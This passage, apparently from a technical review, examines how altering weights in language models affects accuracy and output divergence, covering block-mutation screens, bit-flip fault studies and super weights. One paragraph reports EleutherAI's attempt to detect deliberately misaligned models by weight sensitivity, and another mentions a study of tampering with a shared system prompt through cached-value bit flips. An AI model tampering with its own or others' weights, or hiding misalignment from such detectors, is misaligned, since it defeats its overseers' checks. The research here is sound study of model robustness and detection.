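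The effect of changing a single weight can be too small to measure. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) zeroed individual weights in four small models. The loss changed by amounts ranging from above 0.001 to below 0.000001, where numerical noise hid the effect. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained without forcing weights to zero, zeroing any one of the sampled weights changed the loss by less than 0.0001.

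When only one weight is changed, there are no cross terms with other altered weights, and zeroing a typical small weight is a small change. The Fisher formula should therefore work best for the weights whose effects are hardest to measure. Weights with large effects are easy to test directly, but the formula may rank some of them so low that a researcher wouldn't think to test them.

### How far can the weights move before the output changes?

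Researchers can also fix the change in output and find how far the weights must move to cause it. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) drew random directions in the space of all the weights and searched along each one for the distance at which the average KL reached a target, usually 0.01 nats. A short distance means the model is sensitive in that direction.

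In the two-token model, the Fisher formula gives a distance of √(2 × 0.01/0.105), or 0.44. The exact distance is 0.41 if the weight falls and 0.46 if it rises. For a whole model, Scherlis and Belrose used the distances to estimate the local volume, the size of the region in which the model's predictions stay close to the original's. They preferred KL to the loss partly because KL is always zero at the starting point and needs no correct answers. In the 31-million-parameter Pythia model, the volume grew with the KL target roughly as a quadratic formula predicts.

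This procedure describes the sensitivity of the whole model better than the sensitivity of any particular weight. Moving in a random direction changes almost all the weights at once, so the distance mostly reflects their average Fisher information. A few very sensitive directions can raise that average and shorten nearly every measured distance, even if most weights hardly matter.

EleutherAI, which released the method as a software library called Tyche, tested whether the method could identify models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. EleutherAI expected these models to be more sensitive to weight changes, but on average their outputs changed slightly less than those of the aligned models. Adding noise to the activations instead separated the two kinds of model much better. Tyche also did poorly at detecting anomalous inputs. Its two anomaly scores achieved 0.38 and 0.57, where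 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method based on activations achieved 0.76. EleutherAI then stopped pursuing local volume, arguing that the sensitivity of individual parameters is uninformative because the parameters have no meaning of their own.

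## Do accuracy and output deviation pick out the same weights?

A formula can rank an important weight too low, so a complete map of a model's sensitive weights requires altering each part of the model in turn and running it. Hu and colleagues did this for Llama2-7b and Zephyr. They scored one task by accuracy and others by how much the output text differed from the original model's, and the sensitive places they found were partly different for the two measures. They conclude that the two measures respond differently to the same alterations, but the tasks also differed, which makes the result harder to interpret.

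### The design of the screen

Hu and colleagues divided every attention and feed-forward matrix into non-overlapping blocks of 64 by 64 weights. For each block, they made two altered models, one with all 4,096 weights set to the largest value in the matrix and one with them all set to the smallest. Given the two models' dimensions, that makes about 1.58 million blocks in Llama2-7b and 1.70 million in Zephyr, and twice as many altered models for each task.

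Not all seven tasks were run on both models. Three asked for a short sorting program, twice in Python with different random seeds and once in Java. Three asked for descriptive prose, about the life cycle of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, the achievements of Isaac Newton, and the role of the protein p53 in cancer. The last asked 21 multiple-choice questions on international law from MMLU, after five worked examples. The unaltered model answered 14 of the 21 questions correctly.

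The software capped the Newton and p53 texts at 300 tokens and the other texts at 150, and sampled all of them at a temperature of 0.7. Hu and colleagues counted a description as severely disrupted if the cosine similarity between its word counts and the original's fell below 0.5, and the quiz as severely disrupted if it had 8 or fewer right answers.

### Where the tests agreed and disagreed

The two measures disagree most clearly in the down matrix of Zephyr's layer 30. Alterations in several of its columns severely disrupted the fruit fly text and gave low similarities for Newton and p53. Yet no alteration in the matrix changed any quiz answer. The test covered 14,336 blocks, with 28,672 altered models giving about 600,000 answers in total. Hu and colleagues also found alterations that lowered the quiz score but left the fruit fly text unaffected.

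That matrix is not unusual in having no effect on the quiz. More than a third of Zephyr's matrices had none, including every matrix in layers 23 and 27 and about two-thirds of those after layer 16. In the other tasks, every matrix in both models had some effect. Layer 30 stands out because perturbing the same columns disrupted three different descriptions.

Other alterations were severe by both tests, with a fruit fly similarity below 0.5 and a quiz score of 8 or less. Llama2-7b had 421 of these, all within 21 matrices, and Zephyr had 922, within 14 matrices. In each model, more than 90% of them were in columns of at most four matrices. They made up about 0.013% of all the alterations tried in Llama2-7b and 0.027% in Zephyr.

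Those shares don't show how closely the two tests agree, because that depends on how many alterations were severe by each test. If 1,000 alterations in Llama2-7b were severe by each test, chance would produce less than one overlap, and 421 would be very strong agreement. If 100,000 were severe by each, chance would produce about 3,160 overlaps, and 421 would be fewer than expected. The concentration in a few columns is better evidence that some places matter for both tasks.

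The value matrices contain many of these places. Counting columns in blocks, the lowest quiz scores in most layers came from column 39 of the value matrix in Llama2-7b and column 32 in Zephyr. In the usual layout, the weights in a column multiply the same inputs. Every layer's value matrix takes its inputs from the residual stream, so column 39 multiplies the same 64 entries in every layer. If one of those entries is usually very large, altering any block in the column would have a large effect, whatever the task. This is a plausible explanation for the low scores in these columns, but the screen didn't measure the inputs.

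### Lost answers and missing letters

Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm in the quiz. "Underperforming" alterations brought the score below 10. "Destructive" alterations made the model answer some or all questions with something other than A, B, C or D, and some alterations had both effects.

In the gate matrix of Zephyr's layer 28, every alteration that affected the quiz was destructive, and all of them were in two rows. After 34% of these alterations, the model gave no valid letters. After the rest, it gave a mix of valid and invalid answers, and every valid letter matched the original model's answer, even where that answer was wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest that models with some of these alterations still have the knowledge but can't deliver it consistently.

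Accuracy can't make this distinction. Suppose an altered model gives a letter on only nine questions, each time the same letter as the original, and six of them are correct. It scores 6 out of 21, which counts as severe. The matching letters don't fully prove that its knowledge is intact, because the model may still give a letter only where it was most certain, and it might have lost the other answers. Comparing the probabilities of the four letters on every question would help to settle this.

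Guessing also makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that picked letters at random would get 5.25 of the 21 questions right on average, and it would score 8 or less about 94% of the time. The cut-off for severe disruption therefore includes nearly all models that guess, as well as those that no longer print letters. A guessing model would score 2 or less only about 7% of the time, so scores that low more often indicate missing letters. With so few questions, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so a loss of one or two correct answers is almost no evidence of lost ability.

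### Descriptions that became poems

A few alterations, which Hu and colleagues call "writer" mutations, made Zephyr answer the fruit fly prompt in verse or as a dialogue. One altered copy wrote a free-verse poem that went through the egg, embryo, larva and pupa stages. Another wrote a comic conversation in which a character considers becoming a fly.

Altered models answered 151 short prompts, 101 literary and 50 factual, to test whether the change was general. The copy that wrote the poem began 101 of its answers with the word "staring". The original's most common first word was "The", which began 76 answers. The writer copies produced many more poems, dialogues and first-person stories but did noticeably worse on the factual prompts than the original.

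Higher quiz scores went with better writing. Among the copies that favoured "staring", those whose quiz answers all matched the original's wrote best, and those with low scores had difficulty producing coherent text. Hu and colleagues also report, without showing the data, that the copies that wrote better did about as well as the original on the programming tasks and the full MMLU. A word-count comparison would class many of these copies' texts as severely disrupted, even though the quiz would show no change.

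In the 151-prompt test, an unusual word was the most frequent opening for 2,192 of 136,522 alterations in Zephyr (1.6%) and 1,636 of 127,350 in Llama2-7b (1.3%). These shares overstate how often a random alteration would have this effect, because Hu and colleagues included at most three alterations for each distinct fruit fly text. That left out all the alterations that changed nothing and nearly all of those that produced a common text. The Llama2-7b alterations were also not writers, since they changed the favoured first word but not the form of the text.

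In Zephyr, alterations that produced unusual first words were especially common in the down matrices of layers 1 and 30. In layer 30, they were in the same columns as the alterations that gave low similarity on all three descriptions. At least part of the "disruption" in layer 30 may therefore have been a change of opening or genre rather than a loss of the ability to describe a fruit fly.

This could happen because a block whose weights all have the same value adds the same number to each of its 64 outputs. In a down matrix those outputs go into the residual stream, and after layer 30 only one more layer can change them before the model computes its logits. The alteration could then raise the logits of a few words, such as "staring", almost regardless of the prompt. Alterations that favoured the same first word also tended to share a row, even in different matrices, as one would expect if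 they added to the same entries of the residual stream.

A poem may simply be the most likely continuation once the first word is "staring". The prompt was only "The life cycle of Drosophila:", which doesn't specify a genre. One could test this by making the unaltered Zephyr begin with "staring" and seeing whether it also writes a poem. If it does, the alteration may have changed little more than the first word.

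### Task and measure changed together

In the layer 30 matrix, the disagreement is between the quiz and the prose, not between accuracy and deviation. When no quiz answer changes, accuracy stays the same and the count of changed answers is zero, so both kinds of measure agree on the quiz. They also agree in the reverse cases, because an alteration that lowers the quiz score must have changed some answers, and a distance measure applied to the quiz would have detected that too.

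The screen suggests that the task affects which weights are picked out, even when the measure stays fixed. Hu and colleagues mapped every task by the same rule, counting any change from the original output as an effect. The maps for the Python and Java prompts, which differ by one word, resembled each other less than the two Python maps with different seeds did. The maps for descriptions resembled those for code even less. More alterations usually changed the output for descriptions than for programs, although the fruit fly text had the same 150-token limit.

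The prose is also longer than the quiz answers, so it has more chances to change. If an alteration changed each token independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one change would be 78% in a 150-token text (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) and 95% in a 300-token text, but only 19% across 21 single-letter answers. These figures are rough because token changes cluster and the software's length limit normally includes the prompt. One changed token can also alter the rest of a text, while a wrong letter in the quiz doesn't affect the next question.

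Length can't explain everything, though. In Llama2-7b, about as many alterations affected the quiz as affected the descriptions. For 21 answers to be as likely to change as 150 tokens, each answer would have to be about seven times as likely to change as each token, which is possible if Llama2-7b had low confidence in many answers. In Zephyr's layer 30, none of the 600,000 answers changed, whereas a rate of 1% per answer would have produced about 6,000 changes. Zephyr probably had large margins between the letters on these questions, or the alterations hardly affected the letters' logits relative to one another. In either case, the quiz would be less sensitive per answer as well as shorter.

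The prose test could also have inflated the contrast in two ways. It compared word counts, which ignore meaning, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure uses very little of the information in the text. The descriptions were also sampled, which made them sensitive to small shifts in probability. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two descriptions generated by the unaltered Zephyr under different seeds. If that similarity were often below 0.5, the cut-off would mean little.

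However, sampling noise probably doesn't explain the layer 30 result as a whole, because we wouldn't expect random differences to fall in the same columns for fruit flies, Newton and p53. The columns do seem to affect open-ended prose in Zephyr, but it is much less clear whether they affect its quality, its genre or only its opening words.

### A comparison that separates the two

A researcher would need to use both kinds of measure on both tasks to separate the effect of the measure from that of the task. Hu and colleagues cover three of the four combinations.

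| Task | Capability score | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Law quiz | Right answers out of 21 | Whether any answer changed |
| Descriptive prose | No systematic score | Similarity of word counts |

To fill in the missing combination, a researcher could count the correct facts in each description or measure the altered model's perplexity on a human-written description. The researcher could then rank the blocks four times, once for each combination of task and measure. If the two quiz rankings agreed with each other but differed from both prose rankings, the task would be responsible for the difference. If the two capability rankings agreed and the two distance rankings agreed, but the capability rankings differed from the distance rankings, the measure would be responsible.

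The distances for the two tasks should also be on the same scale. Total variation between next-token distributions would work for both, measured at the answer letter in the quiz and averaged over a fixed text in the prose task. Scoring a fixed text with teacher forcing would also be faster than free writing, because a model can score 150 tokens in one pass but needs about 150 passes to write them.

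Each ranking needs a reliability check. Suppose the researcher splits the law questions in half and the two halves rank the blocks with a correlation of only 0.5, and that two halves of the prose give the same result. Each full test is twice as long as its halves, so its reliability is about 0.67 by the Spearman–Brown formula (2 × 0.5/1.5). A correlation of about 0.67 between quiz and prose would then be the highest one could expect, even if both depended on exactly the same blocks. With 21 questions the accuracy ranking would probably be unreliable, so the quiz would need hundreds of questions. To reduce the computation, the researcher could test a random sample of blocks, as long as the sample also included enough of the rare columns with large effects.

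Felicio's two pruned copies of Gemma show that accuracy and divergence don't always change together on a single task. But pruning changed weights throughout both copies, so they don't show whether the two measures would pick out different weights.

### Later screens

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a clean comparison, though it removed layers instead of altering blocks. It scored Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU in three ways. Two compared likelihoods, and the third had the model write out its answer. Under the likelihood rules, removing a layer near the start of the model did the most harm. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

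The benchmark was the same in each case, so the scoring rule alone can change which layers look important. Song and colleagues interpret the losses in written answers as evidence that reasoning and long-range consistency need the whole depth of the model. But the same pattern could appear if the model failed to give its answers in a readable form, as happened with Zephyr's layer 28. All three scores are versions of accuracy, so the study doesn't test whether accuracy and distance from the original pick out different layers.

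The same study shows that the effect of removing a layer depends on the task even when the scoring rule stays the same. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered likelihood-scored accuracy by up to 80 points on a key-value lookup task, while removing later layers hardly changed it. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math problems, the largest loss in ordinary accuracy was only about 6 points, but removing middle layers also lowered accuracy.

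Other work on layers has found similar results. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing one layer could sharply lower scores on GSM8K and on a programming benchmark, and that the critical layers differed between models and tasks. Which layers matter most can also depend on the capability score used. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to remove, and its results suggest that removing middle layers does less harm to perplexity, while removing deep layers better preserves the abilities needed for particular tasks.

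*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) ran a finer screen, switching off individual units of a small mixture-of-experts model. It measured the change in accuracy on each part of BLiMP, a test in which the model should prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair. The scoring rule is the same for every part, so any difference between the maps for different parts comes from the grammar under test or from sampling error.

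Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, addressed the weakness of word counts with a checklist of 21 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They set between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix to zero, in five models of about 1 billion parameters, and had another language model check the resulting texts for symptoms. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of the texts after damage to feed-forward matrices and in 56.8% after damage to attention matrices. The kinds of symptom differed, however, with feed-forward damage leading more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text.

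This difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared only conditions with similar output length. The comparison between Zephyr's quiz and its prose lacks that control. They also used greedy decoding and the same 20 prompts throughout. The rates of individual symptoms depended somewhat on which model marked the outputs, so the broad difference is more reliable than any single rate.

Roll and colleagues' results differ from those of Hu and colleagues in two ways, probably because the weights were perturbed differently. In the small models, damage in roughly the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect on the symptoms, whereas Zephyr's sensitive columns are in its second-to-last layer. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after zeroing a matrix in a single layer, yet altering 4,096 weights in Zephyr, which is about as large, could ruin the text.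 Zeroing weights removes a contribution, but setting a block to an extreme value adds a large new one, which can disrupt prose even if the model hardly needs the block to write it.

Random changes to the whole model can also have different effects on different tasks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 copies of each Qwen2.5 model they tested, added small random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on seven tasks. They measured specialization as one minus the average correlation between the copies' rankings on different tasks. Specialization rose with model size, and they conclude that the copies are specialists, better at some tasks and worse at others.

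Sampling error lowers these correlations too. If the copies had the same true ranking on all seven tasks, but half the variation in each score came from the particular questions used, the average correlation would be about 0.5 and the copies would look partly specialized. Sampling error could also affect the results of *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026), which made the strengths of the directions in each weight matrix more or less uneven. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the best setting was −0.15 for international law and +0.15 for jurisprudence. But each was picked as the best of several settings, which favours scores that are high by chance.

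Even a real gain on one task may have a shallow cause. When Gan and Isola let the 50 best perturbed copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen vote on GSM8K problems, 19.0% of the answers became right only because their format was now acceptable. Another 12.3% were problems that the original model had solved incorrectly and the vote got right. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random number to each token's logit, then selected and combined the best versions in the same way. This raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on a set of competition mathematics problems from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to all the weights raised it to 74.7%.

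A constant preference for some tokens can therefore change a task score on its own, just as a preference for "staring" alone might produce a poem. But it may not reproduce everything that a perturbation does. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the random search and trained a small add-on, called a "shift adapter", on the answers of 328 improved copies. The shift adapter kept only 48% of their improvement on GSM8K, compared with 92% when it was trained on the answers of an adapter that had been trained directly on the task. If perturbing a block affects the model's prose but not its quiz answers, a direct check would be to look for a fixed change to the unaltered model's logits that has the same effect on both.

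## How much can depend on a single weight, and by which measure?

Hu and colleagues altered 4,096 weights at a time, so their screen can't show how much depends on any one of them. Most single weights probably matter very little, as the tests on Pythia-70m suggested. Research on hardware faults provides a much larger sample. Radiation, electrical noise and ageing chips can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back, and researchers imitate such errors in software by altering a randomly chosen weight.

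### Random errors in one weight

Flipping one bit of a weight can change its value slightly or enormously, depending on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its scale, and mantissa bits that set its digits. In the bfloat16 format, flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes a weight by less than 1%, but flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In float16, another common format with fewer exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768.

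In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit in one random weight of each of three float16 models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They ran 13 benchmarks and tried ten random flips for every question. When the error was present from the start of the prompt, average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.9% on ARC and from 42.4% to 38.2% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Across all 13 benchmarks, the Phi model averaged 65.5% without errors, 64.0% after one flip and 61.9% after two flips in the same weight.

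An average loss of 1.4 points on ARC could mean that nearly every flip did a little harm, or that a few did a lot. The average would fall by the same amount if 2.7% of the flips left the models guessing among four options and the rest did nothing. The evidence favours something close to this. Huang and colleagues ran a test in which they controlled which bit they flipped, though in intermediate values instead of weights. Flipping the top exponent bit left Phi with 62.8% accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%.

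That bit can't explain the whole drop in HumanEval accuracy, which fell by 9.9%. It is one of 16, so if every flip of it made all the programs fail and no other flip did any harm, accuracy would have fallen by only 6.25% of its original value.

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) flipped two bits in one weight, because error-correcting memory repairs single flips. Across errors in both calculations and weights, scores fell by an average of 2.28% of their original values. The largest fall, 13.09%, was for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K after errors in weights. Scores fell by an average of 1.65% on multiple-choice questions and 3.2% on written answers, which fits the earlier point that multiple-choice tests can hide damage.

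They also found that 13.28% of the GSM8K outputs contained repeated or meaningless tokens after weight errors. Two bits chosen at random from 16 include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, so we would expect roughly this share if almost every flip of that bit garbled the text. Their breakdown by bit is consistent with this explanation, as the two highest bits caused most of the garbled outputs and the mantissa bits caused none.

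The same errors hardly affected copies of Qwen2.5-7B that stored each weight in 4 or 8 bits, where flipping a bit can't produce an extremely large number. These copies had nearly the same weights as the original, so most of the harm in the 16-bit model must have come from the number format. A random-error study therefore shows how often an error ruins an answer, but it is weak evidence of how much the model depends on the altered weight.

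### Changed outputs and wrong answers

Studies of random weight errors usually report only scores, so they don't show how many outputs changed without getting worse. Sun, Coalson and colleagues report both scores and changed outputs for errors in the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses which blocks to use. Errors in the router's weights changed its choices in 78.6% of runs. At least one token of the model's translation changed in 47.4% of those runs, or about 37% of all runs. The translations' BLEU score, which measures word overlap, fell by only 2.1%. A router holds a tiny share of a model's weights, so these rates may not apply to errors in other weights.

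Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured both rates more fully, but they flipped bits in cached values rather than weights. They studied deliberate tampering with a system prompt that many users share. They flipped the top mantissa bit of each of 30 randomly chosen cached numbers in Qwen3-8B, which changes a number by a quarter to a half of its value, and tallied the effects on answers that had been correct.

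| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs (MBPP+) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple choice with written reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The programs changed about 25 times as often as the trivia answers but became wrong about equally often. A program is longer than a trivia answer and can be correct in many more forms. The order of these tasks by sensitivity therefore depends on which of the two columns is used.

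Much of the change was no larger than ordinary variation. Without any flipped bit, grouping the requests into different batches changed 11% of the programs but made none of them wrong. On MMLU-Pro, regrouping made 1.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip. Nearly half of the harmed MMLU-Pro answers also lacked the closing tag that the prompt required, so they counted as wrong regardless of the answer reached.

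Changes and harm also occurred on different questions. Changes were most common where margins were small, whereas harm occurred almost entirely on questions that the unaltered model sometimes got wrong when Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled 16 answers. Such questions made up 11% of the trivia set and accounted for all of the harm there. Much of the harm may therefore be the loss of correct answers that the unaltered model already gave inconsistently.

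Weight errors would probably do more damage than these figures suggest. Huang and colleagues found that random flips in cached keys and values lowered ARC scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points, less than flips in weights did. An error in a weight also affects every token the model processes, while an error in the cache affects only what later tokens read from one earlier position.

### From one error to many

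As more bits flip, a model's failures change in kind as well as number. Accuracy doesn't show the change in kind, because every faulty answer is scored as wrong. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped each bit of a model's weights with a set probability, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, and sorted the faulty answers by type. At low rates, most faulty answers were fluent but their reasoning was contradictory or incorrect. At high rates, most were strings of malformed tokens. In programming tasks the change was abrupt, and above a rate of 10⁻⁹ all the faulty outputs were garbled.

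The results at the lowest rates are hard to interpret. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has about 112 billion bits, so a rate of 10⁻¹² flips one bit in every nine copies on average. Most copies were therefore unaltered, and bit flips probably didn't cause at least some of the faulty reasoning. At 10⁻⁹, a copy would have over a hundred flips.

Averages are especially misleading when collapse is rare. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials with OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights, in which each bit had a 3-in-10,000 chance of flipping, probably around 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed nearly normal in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. The study then found single bit flips that could reproduce such a collapse on their own. Two copies with almost the same number of errors can therefore behave very differently, depending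 on whether one of those errors hits a critical bit.

### Super weights

*Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that changing a single weight in LLaMA2-13B could destroy the model's ability to use language. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a quick way to find such weights.

When an input to a down matrix and the weight that multiplies it are both far larger than usual, their product makes up nearly all of one output. To find such a pair, the researcher runs the model on a single prompt and looks for a layer where the down matrix has a huge spike in both its input and its output. In Llama-7B this is layer 2, counting from zero, with spikes at input 7,003 and output 3,968. The weight that connects them is the super weight. The researcher then sets that weight to zero and repeats the search until the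 largest spikes are mostly gone.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues searched had at most three super weights, but Phi-3-mini had six. They describe super weights as always lying in an early layer, though their list for OLMo-7B includes one in layer 24 of 32. Their search used a single prompt. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* repeated the search for spikes in OLMo-1B with 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in every passage.

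The spike enters the residual stream and stays there, at nearly the same size and position, through the later layers. Yu and colleagues call it a super activation. Zeroing Llama-7B's super weight reduced this activation by 75%. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent and its perplexity under each of their treatments.

| Test | Random guessing | Original | Super weight zeroed | 7,000 other large weights zeroed | Super weight zeroed, activation restored |
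|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 41.81 | 19.80 | 41.47 | 26.60 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 75.29 | 39.60 | 74.83 | 54.63 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.35 | 56.93 |
| LAMBADA | about 0 | 73.51 | 0.52 | 69.88 | 12.79 |
| PIQA | 50 | 78.67 | 59.90 | 78.51 | 67.95 |
| SciQ | 25 | 94.60 | 39.40 | 94.40 | 61.70 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 70.01 | 56.12 | 69.14 | 70.01 |
| Average accuracy | 28.6 | 70.11 | 35.14 | 69.22 | 50.09 |
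| WikiText-2 perplexity | – | 5.67 | 1,211.11 | 6.08 | 720.57 |

Zeroing one weight, called the super weight, halved average accuracy and multiplied perplexity by more than 200, so the damage was severe by both measures. Zeroing the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered average accuracy by less than one point.

The damaged model still did somewhat better on average than guessing, which would score 28.6% on these tests. The paper's abstract, however, describes accuracy as reduced to guessing, and its introduction says that accuracy effectively falls to zero. The model kept 35% of its above-chance accuracy on PIQA, 31% on WinoGrande, 29% on ARC-Easy and 21% on SciQ, but less than 1% on LAMBADA.

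The difference probably comes from what each test requires. LAMBADA gives the model a passage without its last word, and the model has to rank the right word above every other token in its vocabulary. In the other tests, the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than one to three alternatives.

### The shift towards stopwords

The output probabilities support this explanation. Yu and colleagues averaged Llama-7B's next-token distributions over 500 LAMBADA prompts and found that zeroing the super weight raised the probabilities of stopwords (very common words and punctuation marks). "The" became about twice as likely, the full stop about five times and the comma about ten times. The probabilities of words with more content fell by a factor of two to three. Stopwords compete with the missing word on LAMBADA, whereas they are not among the options in a multiple-choice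 test.

In one example, the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4% as the next token after "Summer is hot. Winter is". After the super weight was removed, the most probable token was "the", at 9.0%. According to the paper, almost all the probability moved to stopwords, but the distribution also became much flatter, since the top token had only 9.0%.

The paper gives no divergence for this example, but the two figures imply a minimum. The probability of "cold" can't have been more than 9.0% after the change, so total variation at that position was at least 0.72 and KL divergence was at least 1.5 nats. By comparison, Felicio measured an average KL divergence of about 0.1 for typical 4-bit rounding of a whole model.

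As with ordinary weights, the damage depends on the kind of change. Yu and colleagues also multiplied Llama-7B's super weight by various factors. In the range they chart, from about half to three times its original value, average accuracy stayed between roughly 69% and 70.5%. They note that increasing the weight slightly improved accuracy, but gains of a fraction of a point, chosen from several settings, could easily be noise. The more useful finding is that the model tolerated large changes to a weight it couldn't work without, so halving the weight would not have revealed its importance.

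Super weights also can't explain the average harm from random errors. A random error would hit Llama-7B's super weight about once in seven billion times, and many of the possible bit flips would change its value by less than half.

### How much does the activation explain?

Yu and colleagues tested whether the super weight acts through its super activation by zeroing the weight but restoring the activation to its original value in the layer where it first appears. They report that restoring the activation raised average accuracy from 35.14% to 49.94%, recovering 42% of the loss, and conclude that the activation is only part of the explanation.

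Two of the restored scores look like mistakes. HellaSwag returned to 56.93% and WinoGrande to 70.01%, both identical to the original model's scores to the second decimal place. On the other five tests, restoring the activation recovered between 17% and 43% of the loss. It seems more likely that the original scores ended up in the wrong row than that just these two tests recovered fully. The scores in the table also average 50.09%, not the 49.94% given in the text, so the two averages may come from different sets of results. Without HellaSwag and WinoGrande, restoring the activation recovers about 31% of the loss.

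Restoring the activation lowered perplexity from 1,211 to 721. This reversed 41% of the rise in perplexity caused by zeroing the weight, but only 10% of the rise in log-perplexity, which is the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. Zeroing the weight had raised log-perplexity by 5.36, and restoring the activation lowered it by 0.52. The apparent match with the accuracy result therefore depends on using perplexity rather than its logarithm. The restored model gave the text's tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.14%, compared with 17.6% for the original model.

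The activation therefore accounts for between a tenth and two-fifths of the super weight's effect, depending on the measure and the scale. All these estimates support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the activation isn't the whole mechanism, but the 42% figure doesn't measure how much of the mechanism they had explained.

### The same test in other models

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag zeroed super weights in five models, using coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues.

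| Model | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy | WinoGrande accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 61.6% → 49.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 67.5% → 62.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 73.5% → 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 75.3% → 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | 73.9% → 48.2% |

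Perplexity rose enormously in all five models, so the phenomenon isn't peculiar to Llama-7B. But whether OLMo-7B or Phi-3-mini suffered more depends on the measure. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose 4,400-fold, compared with about 370-fold for Phi-3-mini, but it lost only 13 points on ARC-Easy while Phi-3-mini lost 48.

Subramanian and colleagues attribute OLMo-7B's smaller loss of accuracy, compared with OLMo-1B's, to its greater capacity. But capacity doesn't easily explain why accuracy fell to chance in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are about as large. Their other explanation is more convincing. They scored ARC-Easy by picking the option with the lowest perplexity, and the correct option can still have the lowest perplexity even when the model can no longer write coherent text.

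Perplexity can rise 4,400-fold without changing which option a model chooses. A rise of that size adds 8.4 to the logarithm of perplexity, as would happen if a perturbation lowered the log-probability of every token by 8.4. An option whose tokens had averaged −2.0 would fall to −10.4, and one that had averaged −2.5 would fall to −10.9, so the model would still choose the first and its accuracy would stay the same. Real damage is less uniform, and OLMo-7B did lose some accuracy, but a large shared shift would explain most of the difference between its perplexity and accuracy results.

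Perplexity is also a flawed measure of severity, because it can become infinite if the software rounds a single token's probability to zero. The last two rows therefore don't show that Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B predicted most of the text worse than OLMo-7B did. The comparison for OLMo-7B is also incomplete, because the test zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for that model.

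Changing many important weights slightly can be as harmful as removing a few. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 weights they ranked highest in OLMo-1B, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down matrices raised it to 64.2%, though they tried this only once. Tripling the one super weight in Llama-7B, by contrast, had done little harm. The models and methods differ, but the results suggest that individually harmless changes can together wreck a model, as the cross terms in a sensitivity formula would allow.

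The same study also zeroed the two largest weights in the down matrices of five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2%, and accuracy on ARC-Easy changed by at most 0.4 points. Subramanian and colleagues present this as evidence that not all models collapse when they lose super weights. But they chose these weights by size alone, without looking for activation spikes. The 7,000 large weights in Llama-7B had already shown that size is a poor guide, and this result is further evidence of that. Qwen's largest weights were bigger than OLMo-1B's (1.20 against 0.83), yet removing them had almost no effect. Showing that these five models have no super weights would require running the spike search on each of them and zeroing whatever it finds.

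## How are deliberate edits to weights judged?

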